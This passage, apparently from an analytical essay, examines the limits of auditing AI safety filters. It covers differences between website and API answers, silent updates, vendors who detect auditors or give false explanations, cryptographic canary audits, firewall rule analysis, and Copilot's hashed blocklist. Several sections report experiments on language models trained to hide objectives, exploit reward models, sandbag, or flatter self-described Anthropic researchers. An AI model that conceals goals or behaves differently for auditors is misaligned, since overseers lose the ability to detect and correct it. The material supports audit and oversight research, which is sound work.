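An audit measures the answers that the auditors receive. The results help a buyer only if the buyer's users get the same answers, both during the audit and after it. The first premise of the substitution argument is that they do, and this can be false even when the vendor isn't trying to deceive anyone.

### Websites, accounts and countries

Vendors often offer one model through both a website and an API. Auditors usually prefer the API, because a program can send it thousands of messages. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, tested whether the two channels give the same answers. During one week in October 2025 they sent 100 statements on sensitive subjects to Gemini and ChatGPT through each channel, always from California. They compared the answers in pairs to see which was more restricted, for instance because it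 refused or added warnings. Two of the researchers judged the pairs together, and two language models judged them separately. The table shows for how many statements each channel was more restrictive.

| Judge | Gemini website | Gemini API | ChatGPT website | ChatGPT API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

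All the judges found the websites more restrictive, but they disagreed widely about how much. The human figures are weak evidence of any difference. If each channel were equally likely to be the stricter one, there would still be a 38 per cent chance of the website coming out ahead by at least 6 to 4. But when a separate classifier rated each answer on its own, Gemini's API came out as more restrictive than its website.

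Lipphardt and colleagues also sent each statement only once per channel, so some of the differences between channels may be due to chance. Sending every statement twice through the same channel would have shown how many. The channels probably differ in more than their filters, since ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long on the website as through the API, for reasons the researchers could not determine.

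A small average difference between a model's app and its API can hide an important one. In 2024, six names made ChatGPT stop responding in its apps but not through its API, and so few names would barely change any average.

A filter's results can also depend on the account, as with the exempt client in the invented filter, or on the country. The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology companies, had to attach a country code to every query when it studied Google's advertising system. It used "US", so *How We Discovered Google's Hate Blocklist for Ad Placements on YouTube* (2021) limits its findings to the United States.

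### Chance and silent updates

Even one account can get different answers to the same message. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly for two weeks, and the probabilities it gave to possible next words kept fluctuating. Servers process many customers' requests together, and both the other requests in a batch and the hardware that runs the batch can slightly change the arithmetic.

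For most messages, such fluctuations would not affect a filter's decision. But if a message scores 0.7 on average and the threshold is also 0.7, the filter might block it about half the time. The first premise should therefore be that each message has the same chance of being blocked whether an auditor or a user sends it.

Updates are a bigger problem. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Some changes are accidental. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues recall in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure worsened Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone identified them. At their peak, the faults affected 16 per cent of requests to one model, so users of the same product got answers of different quality on the same day.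 xAI's chatbot Grok had three incidents that year in which altered instructions reached users of X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### Google's advertising blocklist

An audit can prompt a vendor to change its filter. In November 2020 The Markup examined how Google let advertisers search for YouTube videos to advertise on. *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* (2021) reported that Google blocked searches for "Black Lives Matter" and "Black power" but allowed "White lives matter" and "White power". It also blocked "Muslim fashion" while allowing "Christian fashion".

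An advertiser could not tell from the website whether Google had blocked a term, because the site showed no videos both when Google blocked a term and when it found nothing. The journalists looked at the data Google's servers sent to the page. They submitted 20 random strings of letters, for which no videos should exist, and 150 terms based on examples of content that YouTube prohibits. The random strings returned a set of labels with no videos under them. Most of the 150 terms returned a completely empty packet, which the journalists could then use to identify a block.

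*How We Discovered Google's Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements* (2021) reports results for 62 terms related to racial and social justice. Google at first blocked 20 of them, three only partially. After The Markup asked for comment, Google blocked another 32, including "Black excellence" and "civil rights", bringing the blocked share to 83.9 per cent. Out of a separate list of 86 hate terms, Google had blocked 28 before the investigation and left only three available to advertisers afterwards.

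The new blocks returned the same data as random letters, so the journalists' test could no longer distinguish a blocked term from one with no videos. The journalists could still recognise the 32 new blocks because they had previously received full results for those terms. A future auditor would have no earlier results for a term that nobody had tested. She could search YouTube itself, and if it had thousands of videos about "civil rights", an empty result in the advertising system would be strong evidence of a block. An empty result for an obscure phrase would be much weaker evidence. The change therefore made the list harder to study, though The Markup overstates slightly in saying that it shielded Google from future scrutiny.

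Nobody outside Google knows whether that was the purpose. Google's spokesman did not dispute the findings but would not say why the company had expanded the block. He later told The Markup (2021) that videos about Black Lives Matter could and did carry advertising. Google also said, in a statement reported by Business Insider, that other layers of enforcement had kept advertisements from running against the hateful content. Queries to the search tool could not test those layers.

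### Fixing only what the auditor sees

A vendor can also use what it knows about auditors' queries to make a product look better than it is. In December 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents about the Ad Library, Meta's public database of advertisements. According to the version in Carrier Management (2025), Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users searched for most often when looking for scams. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that appeared fraudulent. One stated aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Meta denied the removals were for show and said they were genuine enforcement.

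Both descriptions could be true, because the deleted advertisements were gone for everyone. But the searches Meta had cleaned up no longer showed how common scams were elsewhere. A safety-filter vendor could do the same with an auditor's test messages. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 500 of her 10,000 messages, and the vendor adds those 500 to a list of exceptions. If she sends all 10,000 again, the filter will treat her like any other user, and the error rate she measures will fall from 5 per cent to zero. The error rate on users' other messages will hardly change.

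### The bouncer problem

Some filters give a reason for a block, but a single reason proves very little about the rules that inspection would reveal. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) explains why with the example of a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. He tells a rejected customer that white shoes are not allowed. The customer is wearing white shoes, so nothing he can see contradicts the explanation.

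A dishonest vendor can automate false explanations of its filter's decisions. It decides with its real rule, then constructs an acceptable rule that would have produced the same decision in that case and presents this second rule as the reason. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that such a rule always exists, so nobody can detect the lie from a single decision and its explanation.

Comparing two decisions can expose a false reason. If a bouncer says he turned someone away for wearing white shoes but lets in someone else wearing them, the shoes can't have been the real reason. An auditor can likewise look for two inputs that are alike in every respect the filter is allowed to consider but get different decisions. Suppose a filter blocks a complaint because of the name in it, but the stated reason is abusive language. The auditor can change the name and send the complaint again. If it goes through,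 the stated reason is false or at least incomplete.

Finding such a pair can take many attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on German credit records and swapped details such as age and sex between applicants. Swapping all four details they treated as discriminatory changed 4.25 per cent of decisions, while swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27 per cent. At these rates, an auditor would need about 107 to 1,700 pairs to be 99 per cent confident of finding a contradiction. Le Merrer and Trédan give a range of 160 to 2,555 pairs for 99 per cent confidence, but those figures correspond to 99.9 per cent.

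The method assumes that the auditor can change only the forbidden feature and that the decisions don't vary by chance. It also assumes that the vendor applies its real rule to the auditor. A vendor that recognises her can apply a different rule and still give consistent decisions and plausible reasons.

### Changing the filter after the audit

A vendor might answer every query honestly, then replace the filter the next day. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) ask when an audit's result would still hold after such a change. They assume that the auditor knows which family of models the vendor uses, and that the new model must give the same answers to her past queries because she could repeat them. An audit is manipulation-proof if its estimate would remain nearly correct for every model in the family that agrees with those answers.

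Suppose an auditor knows that a filter blocks all messages over a certain length and nothing else. If it allows a message of 500 characters and blocks one of 501, the limit must be 500. She then knows from two queries how the filter treats every message, and the vendor can't change the limit without contradicting one of the two results.

A random sample from a more flexible filter gives no such protection. Suppose there are 2,000 possible messages about some group, and the filter blocks 100 of the 1,000 that the auditor samples. Her estimate that it blocks 10 per cent may be very accurate at the time. But if the vendor's model can produce any pattern of decisions, it could later allow or block all 1,000 untested messages without changing any answer she received. The true rate could then be anywhere from 5 to 55 per cent.

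Yan and Zhang describe a method that chooses queries to narrow this range as efficiently as possible, but finding the best queries is computationally intractable. Their more practical method relies on training models from the vendor's family.

With highly flexible models, even the best choice of queries is no help. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider the difference between a filter's blocking rates for two groups, which can be anything from −1 to 1. If the auditor has tested a share *s*<sub>1</sub> of all possible inputs about one group and *s*<sub>2</sub> of those about the other, the vendor can still move the difference within a range of width

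2 − (*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>)

Testing 10 per cent of each group's inputs only reduces the width from 2 to 1.8. No strategy for choosing inputs can do better than random sampling, because a model that can fit any pattern may treat each input independently of the rest.

The formula assumes a finite set of inputs and a model that can fit every possible pattern of decisions on them. Godinot and colleagues extend the conclusion to models that can fit any decisions on a limited number of inputs while staying accurate on the rest, as large neural networks often can. They also tested four kinds of model on three datasets and found that the more flexible ones left more room for manipulation.

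These results concern what a vendor could do, including things no sensible vendor would do. For example, a filter that suddenly blocked every untested message about Muslims would draw many complaints. The theorem doesn't make random sampling any worse at estimating the filter's current error rate, but it undermines the hope that well-chosen queries could guarantee how the filter will behave later.

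### Catching false answers with prior knowledge

A vendor could also lie during the audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes a vendor that knows which queries come from the auditor and changes some of its answers so that two groups seem to get equal treatment. The auditor has a private set of examples with labels she trusts. If the vendor's answers disagree with those labels more often than a competent honest model's would, she concludes that the vendor has altered its answers.

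The auditor has to tolerate some disagreement with her labels, because a filter makes mistakes even when the vendor reports its answers truthfully. Suppose she has 1,000 labelled messages, half about each of two groups, and accepts up to 150 disagreements. If the vendor's real filter disagrees with her on 100, the vendor can falsify 50 more answers without exceeding the limit. Changing 50 decisions about one group from "block" to "allow" lowers that group's measured blocking rate by 10 percentage points.

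In experiments on celebrity photographs and census records, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found that vendors could hide differences of 10 to 20 points. When the task was to detect smiles, the amount a vendor could hide shrank towards zero as queries rose to 5,000. On harder tasks, where honest models err more often, some unfairness remained undetectable even with more queries.

The labels also have to stay secret. A vendor that knows both the labels and the auditor's limit can provably find answers that look fair and honest, as long as such answers exist and the limit is loose enough for an honest vendor to pass. Labels from a public dataset provide no protection against a vendor that looks them up. For a safety filter, even private labels can be unreliable, because people disagree about which messages should be blocked.

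Another approach is to conceal which answers the auditor will use. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, first show how few false answers a provider needs to mislead an ordinary audit. With 400 queries, 200 about each group, each altered answer can change the measured difference between the groups by half a percentage point, so two can hide one percentage point of it.

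In their protocol, the vendor has to answer a much larger set of queries in advance. The auditor then retrieves a random selection of the answers through a cryptographic method that prevents the vendor from learning which ones she has read. She includes some "canaries", queries whose true answers she already knows, perhaps because she sent them earlier from an ordinary account. If *m* of the *n* answers are false and the vendor fails to recognise a canary with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *k* canaries exposes the manipulation is

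1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With two false answers in 400, five canaries and *q* = 0.8, the chance of catching the vendor is only 2 per cent. If the 400 queries are hidden among 2,000, a vendor that wants to be 95 per cent sure of passing might falsify about 220 answers, and the chance of catching it rises to 37 per cent. The figure of 220 is an upper bound on what the vendor needs, so it might pass with fewer false answers and a smaller risk of being caught.

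Small groups make manipulation easier. In a test with hate-speech data, the smallest group made up about 8 per cent of the set, and the chance of detection remained very small even with 50 canaries. The protocol also requires the vendor's cooperation, and it does not prevent the vendor from running a special filter over the whole set, which only the canaries can reveal.

### Detecting a change

Auditors who suspect that a filter has changed can send the same messages again. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 fixed prompts. The filter blocked 50 of them in March and blocks 80 in June. If she treats the two runs as independent samples, the average blocking rate is 6.5 per cent, and she can compare the rise with the variation she would expect by chance:

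*z* = (0.08 − 0.05) / √(0.065 × 0.935 × (1/1000 + 1/1000)) ≈ 2.7

If nothing had changed, she would see a difference at least this large, in either direction, about once in 150 comparisons. That is fairly strong evidence from a single comparison. If she ran the test every day and applied the same standard, she would get two or three false alarms a year.

She can do better by comparing the decisions prompt by prompt. Suppose 35 prompts went from allowed to blocked and five went the other way. Random variation should produce about as many moves in each direction, so she can calculate

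*z* = (35 − 5) / √(35 + 5) ≈ 4.7

If the filter's decisions never vary by chance, even one changed decision proves that something is different.

But if the vendor has added a rule that affects one prompt in 100,000, her set has only a 1 per cent chance of containing such a prompt. Sending the same set every month doesn't improve her chances. With 1,000 new prompts each month, the chance would reach 11 per cent after a year, but she could no longer compare results prompt by prompt. She could send a mix of repeated and new prompts each month.

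Researchers have recently developed much cheaper tests of whether a provider has silently replaced or altered a language model. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services by sending a single letter and comparing the average probabilities of the possible next words. In laboratory tests, this method could detect one step of additional training. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the cheaper of two existing methods. However, only 23 per cent of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities.

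The 2026 method needs only the model's words. It uses "border inputs", for which two possible next words are almost exactly tied. A slight change to the model can break the tie, so an input that used to produce both words produces only one. To find border inputs, the researchers send random inputs three times each, with the model's randomness setting as low as possible, and keep those that get different answers. On most commercial services, they needed fewer than 1,500 requests to find some. Chauvin and colleagues report that their method costs one-thirtieth as much as earlier methods with the same limited access.

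The same idea should work for a filter's classifier. A message that scores just below the threshold is more likely to reveal a small change than one that scores 0.1. But if the vendor adds a name to a separate blocklist, the classifier and the decisions on borderline messages stay the same, so the tests miss the change. These tests also can't show why a system changed, because new hardware can have an effect similar to that of a new model.

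A dishonest provider may recognise an auditor's test queries and send them to the original model, while users get an altered one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed to avoid suspicious query patterns. It compares the service's answers with those of an authentic copy of the model that the auditor runs herself. This is possible for a model that anyone can download, but an auditor of a secret filter has no authentic copy.

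### Testing as an ordinary user

The simplest precaution is to test without notice. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that current regulatory practice requires auditors to notify companies in advance, which gives a company time to prepare a more lenient filter. The vendor may still notice an unannounced test once it starts, since few ordinary customers send thousands of sentences that differ by one word. A government tester might keep the questions secret beforehand, but the vendor receives them during the test, so each later audit needs new ones.

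Auditors can also use ordinary accounts and the same website or app as everyone else. This makes them harder to recognise and avoids the differences between channels, but it is slow. Lipphardt and colleagues had to enter their prompts on the websites by hand because the sites stopped their program, and Twitch kept banning the accounts of the researchers who audited AutoMod. Spreading the queries over many accounts helps, but a vendor's terms may forbid it, and each account still shows only what the filter does for that type of customer in that country.

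The most direct way to test whether auditors and users face the same filter is to replay real traffic. Suppose one of the chatbot vendor's clients keeps its own record of 10,000 customer messages and the filter's decisions, including 500 blocks. An auditor sends the messages again from her account. If the vendor lets auditors through in half the cases where it would block a customer, about 250 of the blocked messages will now get through. To rule out a filter update as the cause, she can send each message from her account and a customer's account at nearly the same time.

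Customers' messages may contain names, addresses and card numbers, so the client needs a lawful basis for sharing them. Removing these details protects the customers but may also remove whatever triggered the filter. Some decisions depend on earlier messages in the conversation, which the auditor would also have to replay. A vendor that stores past decisions could recognise the repeated messages and return the old decisions, which would hide any later changes to the filter.

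## What reading the rules reveals, and what it misses

An auditor who gets the same answers as everyone else still learns only how the filter behaves. The third premise of the substitution argument is that a buyer needs to know nothing more. One way to test this premise is to look at filters whose rules someone has read and ask what that person learned that queries would not have shown. Network firewalls provide the longest record because the companies that run them can both read the rules and probe the firewall from outside.

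### Letting a program read the rules

A network firewall controls which connections may pass between a company's computers and the internet. It filters mostly by the addresses of the sender and recipient and the port at each end, rather than by the content of the message. A port is a number from 0 to 65,535 that usually identifies a service such as email. Each rule covers certain addresses and ports and either passes or drops their traffic. The firewall checks the rules in order and applies the first one that matches.

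Firewall rules are much simpler than a classifier, but people still find them hard to follow. *Fang* (2000), by Alain Mayer, Avishai Wool and Elisha Ziskind, compares their readability to assembly code, a language close to a processor's own instructions. A correct rule in the wrong place can change the effect of the rules below it, and a large company may have to combine the rules of several firewalls to find out what traffic it allows.

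The three researchers therefore wrote a program that reads the rules and works out how they treat whole ranges of addresses and ports. Suppose the first rule drops ports 0 to 99, the second passes ports 50 to 200, and the firewall drops everything else. Subtracting the first range from the second leaves ports 100 to 200 open. A tester who knew nothing about the rules would have to try all 65,536 ports to be sure of this. Users of the first version often did not know what to ask it, so a later version runs the important queries automatically.

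*Offline firewall analysis* (Mayer, Wool and Ziskind, 2005) explains why reading a firewall's rules is preferable to probing it. For a single pair of machines, there are about 4.3 billion combinations of sender's and recipient's ports. Trying them all at a thousand probes a second would take seven weeks, and a tester who tries fewer may miss the one opening an attacker needs. She can also test only the routes that start from her own position in the network. If she forges the sender's address to find out whether the firewall accepts forgeries, the reply goes to the forged address instead of to her. If the machine behind an opening is switched off, she gets no reply, although the opening will still be there when the machine is back on.

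Mayer and colleagues add that probing starts only after a faulty rule is in use, and that the usual tools check for traffic the firewall wrongly lets through. Companies tend to discover over-blocking by waiting for complaints.

Some of these problems are worse for AI filters, and others disappear. There are far more possible messages than combinations of ports, and an auditor's account and country limit what she can see, much as a tester's position in a network does. But a safety filter normally returns a decision on every query, so the problem of the switched-off machine doesn't arise. Auditors can also test for over-blocking as easily as for under-blocking.

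A large enterprise's firewall had an error that both kinds of audit would probably have missed. One rule let in traffic for a server that carried Usenet discussion groups. The administrator had defined that service in two lines. The first was correct, but the second had the right port number in the wrong column, so it admitted any traffic that gave this number as its source port, which senders can choose. Mayer and colleagues think that even an expert reading the rules would very likely have overlooked the mistake, because the service had a sensible name and the number was "half an inch away from being perfect". A tester would have had no special reason to try that source port. The researchers' program found the error by computing what the rule allowed.

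They were developing the program as a commercial product, so they had an interest in such examples. Still, the case shows that "reading the rules" can mean looking through them or having a program calculate their consequences. A person who looks through a list may miss what it implies, but a program that works through every rule can prove a universal claim, such as that no outside machine can reach the payroll server through the firewall. The same approach would work for a safety filter's word list, since a program could check all 1,000 terms against 10 million names in moments.

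The program also found rules that did not appear in the firewall's main table. On Check Point firewalls, certain options in a separate menu add rules. In the enterprise's case, three of these rules, created by the default settings, let some kind of traffic pass from anywhere to anywhere, so an administrator who read only the table would have thought the firewall was stricter than it was.

### Errors in firewall rules

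Wool used the program's successors to count mistakes in real companies' rules, first in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) and then in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010).

| | 2004 study | 2010 study |
|---|---|---|
| Rule sets | 37 | 84 |
| Years of collection | 2000–2001 | 2003–2005 |
| Manufacturers | Check Point | Check Point and Cisco |
| Types of error counted | 12 | 36 |
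| Let in dangerous traffic | almost 80% had inbound rules admitting any service | 42% admitted Microsoft file-sharing services |

In the first study, nine of the twelve errors each appeared in more than half of the firewalls, and only one firewall had just one error. In the second, more than 60 per cent of the firewalls had a rule that allowed any service to reach any destination from some part of the network.

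More complex configurations had more errors. For Check Point firewalls, Wool's second study measures complexity as

*FC* = rules × interfaces + objects

where an interface is a connection to a network and an object is a named machine or group of machines. The expected number of errors, out of 36, is roughly

8 log<sub>10</sub>(*FC*) − 10

A firewall with 79 rules, 4 interfaces and 572 objects, the median for each, has a complexity of 888 and about 14 expected errors. A firewall's behaviour doesn't reveal its complexity, because a simple configuration and a complicated one can make identical decisions. A buyer choosing between two such filters has good reason to prefer the simple one, because the next person to edit the complicated one is probably more likely to make a mistake.

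Reading the rules also helped Wool explain where some errors came from. In the first study, configurations on newer versions of Check Point's firewall averaged 7.17 errors, compared with 9.63 on older ones. Check Point had changed several default settings, which could have prevented up to five of the twelve errors. Wool thinks the improvement was smaller than that because customers who upgraded an existing firewall kept their old settings. In the second study, newer versions had no clear advantage, but Wool counted only errors in rules that customers write themselves, which changing the defaults would not fix.

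Wool's samples came from organisations that were willing to pay for an audit or for auditing software, so their firewalls may have been worse than average. Reading the rules also did not show him whether they matched the companies' written policies, which he did not have, so he counted violations of common industry guidelines instead. For example, he did not know which machines were web servers, which have to accept visitors from outside. In *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (Wool, 2009), he therefore counted an error if outsiders could reach more than 256 addresses with web traffic, since few networks have that many web servers. He applied a similar limit to outgoing email but acknowledged that a small company might have good reason to exceed it.

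Even though Wool could read the configuration, he had to supply his own standard for judging it, just as researchers do when they audit moderation services by querying them.

Working out the policy from the rules is itself a research problem. Tongaonkar, Inamdar and Sekar, in *Inferring Higher Level Policies from Firewall Rules*, describe how administrators start with rules that implement a policy, then add, delete and reorder them as needs change. *Provably Secure Networks* (2017) examines a firewall with about 2,983 rules at the Technical University of Munich. When the university's researchers computed a policy from their stated security goals, it did not exactly match the rules. The goals themselves were imprecise, because the general principle of protecting internal machines from outside access had many exceptions.

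### Reconstructing a firewall from outside

*Firewall policy reconstruction by active probing* (Samak, El-Atawy and colleagues, 2006) describes attempts to recover firewall policies by probing alone. One approach starts from single probes and grows them into regions. This suits firewalls because their rules usually cover unbroken ranges. If a firewall passes port 100 and drops port 300, a tester can find a boundary between them in eight probes by repeatedly halving the range.

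*FireCracker* (Samak, El-Atawy and Al-Shaer, 2007) aims to discover a policy "semantically equivalent" to the original, without prior knowledge of the network. Two policies are equivalent if they make the same decisions. Samak and colleagues write from the point of view of an attacker, who needs only that equivalence.

According to Mayer and colleagues, administrators also regularly need to know what a change to the rules will do, and two policies that make the same decisions today, like the two "fraud" lists, can make different decisions after an edit.

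### Why the payment-card standard requires both

Companies that handle card payments must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which the card companies' joint council maintains. Wool lists it among several sets of rules with specific sections on configuring and auditing firewalls. The current version requires companies to review their firewall configurations at least every six months. It also requires penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the network, at least once a year and after any significant change.

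The two requirements make sense together because each covers problems that the other tends to miss. Suppose a shop's firewall still has a rule that lets in a former supplier's machines. A penetration tester working from her own address would find nothing, because the rule admits only the supplier, but a reviewer would see a rule for a company the shop no longer does business with. The standard requires a defined business need for every service a company allows through, and observing a rule's behaviour can't establish that need.

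Suppose the reviewer approves a rule that admits web traffic to the payment page because the shop needs it. A tester might then discover a problem that isn't in the rules, such as a known security flaw in the software behind the page or an old wireless connection that bypasses the firewall. Mayer and colleagues advocate reading the rules, but they suggest analysing the configuration first and then testing the machines that turn out to be most exposed.

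A buyer of a safety filter could do the same. If she read the invented filter's rules, she would see that step 2 exempts one client, and she could ask the vendor to justify it. She could then test whether the abuse classifier in step 5 stops the insults her customers type.

### Copilot's blocked words

Outsiders rarely get to read an AI filter's rules, but in 2021 the software that users installed for GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests computer code, included a list of 1,170 blocked terms. GitHub had replaced each term with a hash, a number that is easy to compute from a word but hard to turn back into one. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, decoded much of the list by hashing likely words and looking for matches.

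The Register reported the results in September 2021. Besides slurs, the list contained "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Users could have found some of these words by typing them and noticing that Copilot made no suggestions. But without the decoded list, they could not easily have told whether a word list or a classifier was blocking the suggestions.

Anyone could count the list's entries without decoding them, so Dolan-Gavitt knew how many terms he had yet to find. Queries can't reveal that total. Citizen Lab found 60,774 rules on Chinese search platforms but never learned how many it had missed.

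A hashed list can also prove that a word is absent. If a name's hash is not on the list, neither is the name, provided the auditor knows how the program prepares words before hashing them. She could check 10 million names on her own computer without sending a single query. Matches are less certain, because two words can have the same hash. If each hash is one of 2<sup>32</sup> possible numbers, then about

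10,000,000 × 1,170 / 2<sup>32</sup> ≈ 2.7

of the names would match by coincidence. She could test those few on the live product.

One entry, "q rsqrt", resembles the name of a function in the video game Quake III. Earlier that summer, programmers had shown Copilot reproducing this function almost word for word and attaching the wrong licence to it. GitHub presumably added the entry to stop that. The list doesn't give reasons, so this is still an inference, but it is much easier to make for someone who can see the entry than for a user who only notices a missing suggestion.

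The list doesn't cover other safeguards that GitHub might have run on its own servers, and it can't show how often a blocked term spoiled a useful suggestion. To estimate how often that happened, someone would have to try Copilot on a sample of real programming work.

### Meta's standards for its chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. It allowed them to have romantic or sensual conversations with children and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic.

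A tester who saw a chatbot write such an argument before the report came out could not have known whether Meta permitted the argument or prohibited it but had a filter that missed it. More queries would not have told her. If the chatbot complied 90 times out of 100, the filter could be very poor, or the policy could be permissive and the ten refusals accidental.

The difference matters to anyone deciding what to do next. A vendor with a faulty filter will probably treat the tester's report as a bug, but if the vendor's policy is permissive, there is no bug to fix, and a more accurate filter would only follow the policy more faithfully. Parents, regulators and business customers would also judge a mistake differently from a deliberate choice. This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that a buyer only needs to know how a filter behaves.

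By Meta's account, however, the document did not fully reflect the company's actual policy. Meta's spokesman said that the passages about children were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently. A reader also couldn't tell from the document how often the chatbots said such things, and would need queries or Meta's own records to find out.

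A written policy can also be better than the filter meant to enforce it. Someone who had read only Twitch's guidelines would have expected AutoMod to allow empowering messages, but it blocked most of them.

### Experiments with different kinds of access

These cases show what particular readers happened to find. In several experiments, researchers have compared kinds of access more systematically by hiding something in a language model and asking auditors to look for it. The experiments tested models rather than separate safety filters, but many filters now contain a language model.

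In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit known weaknesses in the automated raters that score models' answers during training. The model learned to seek high scores even where this made its answers worse for users, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams that did not know about this objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data discovered the objective, but the fourth, which could only send queries, did not.

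This result supports inspection, but one team is very little evidence about the value of queries. Even if access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. The successful teams could also search the model's training data and study its internals, which *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, treats as separate auditing methods. Because the other team could do neither, the comparison can't show which method was more useful.

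A later exercise, *Auditing games for sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), studied models that deliberately do worse on tests than they could. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), black-box access was not enough to identify these models either.

Sheshadri and colleagues' own results are much more favourable to black-box methods. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After each investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The table shows some of the results.

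| Additional tool | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | no | 58.0% |
| Having the model write users' messages | no | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answers | no | 51.6% |
| Adjusting the internals to make the model more honest | yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked from outside the model, without reading or altering its internals. Tools that did use the internals helped with some models, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent in the easiest group, but they never matched the best outside tools. On the hardest group of models, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

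One of the hidden behaviours resembles the exemption in the invented filter. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, and none of the tools that used the model's internals helped. When the agent had the model write users' messages, some of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

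That is an impressive result for a black-box method, but it would not transfer to most safety filters. The successful tools required the ability to choose the start of the model's answer, make the model write as the user, or give it raw text outside the conversation format. A filter that returns only "allow" or "block" can't be made to continue an answer or write a user's message. The exemption in the invented filter is also a line of code that no model has learned, so no model could reveal it.

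The weaker performance of the inside tools doesn't show that inspection is useless either. They gave the agent measurements of a neural network's activity, which are difficult to interpret, rather than a list of rules or the vendor's training records. For models that had learned to cheat on programming problems, one tool correctly pointed to features connected with the input and output of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that finding evidence of a behaviour is easier than working out what the behaviour is. They also expect that more capable agents may make better use of the tools.

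The analogy with firewalls fails here. Mayer and colleagues' program could calculate everything a firewall would allow because the firewall's rules have an exact meaning that a program can work through. A classifier's weights also determine its decisions exactly, but even someone with all the weights must run the classifier to find out whether it will block "Being gay is great".

Inspection seems to work better when the auditor has a baseline for comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues report that Minder and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent a model's internal activity before and after additional training. The agent identified the subject of the training much more accurately than it could by prompting. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow additional training leaves unusually clear traces. A behaviour that developed gradually over a model's whole training might be much harder to detect.

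### Checking discoveries against the training data

The auditors in these experiments knew that something was hidden in every model, whereas an auditor of a real filter doesn't know whether it has hidden rules, or how many. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), by Rager, Wendler and colleagues, comes closer to a real audit because it looks for a whole list of topics that a model refuses to discuss.

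Their program repeatedly gets a model to name subjects it would avoid, checks whether it refuses to discuss them, and uses the results to search for more. They first tried it on Tulu 3, whose developers had published its safety training data, so the researchers could compare the program's discoveries with a list of 36 topics in that data. With 1,000 prompts, the program found 31 of the 36 topics.

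Finding 86 per cent of the topics with so few resources is a strong result for querying. It would give a buyer a general idea of what a model avoids, but it would not be enough to certify that no other topic is forbidden. The researchers could count the five missing topics only because the developers had published the training data. When they applied the same method to models from companies that keep such data secret, they could report the topics they found but not what share of the total these made up.

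Training data is also an imperfect guide to what a model will refuse. A model can fail to learn a refusal its developers tried to teach, or extend a refusal to subjects the training data didn't include. The 36 topics are a good record of what the developers intended, but seeing what the model learned means looking at its answers.

### Necessary or insufficient?

Casper and colleagues call black-box access insufficient for rigorous audits, while Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call it the minimum that auditors should have. These positions are compatible, since Cen and Alur also say that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it followed good practice. The two teams disagree about how much the other kinds of access are worth and how often auditors need them.

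Cen and Alur mainly argue that most information about how a company built an AI system doesn't determine how the system behaves. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the training method and even on the random numbers used at the start. Knowing the method or the model's general structure isn't enough to determine its behaviour either. Two abuse classifiers with the same structure and training examples could therefore disagree about whether "you people are useless" is abusive. Only the finished model provides evidence about the system people will use, and querying is the least intrusive way to examine it.

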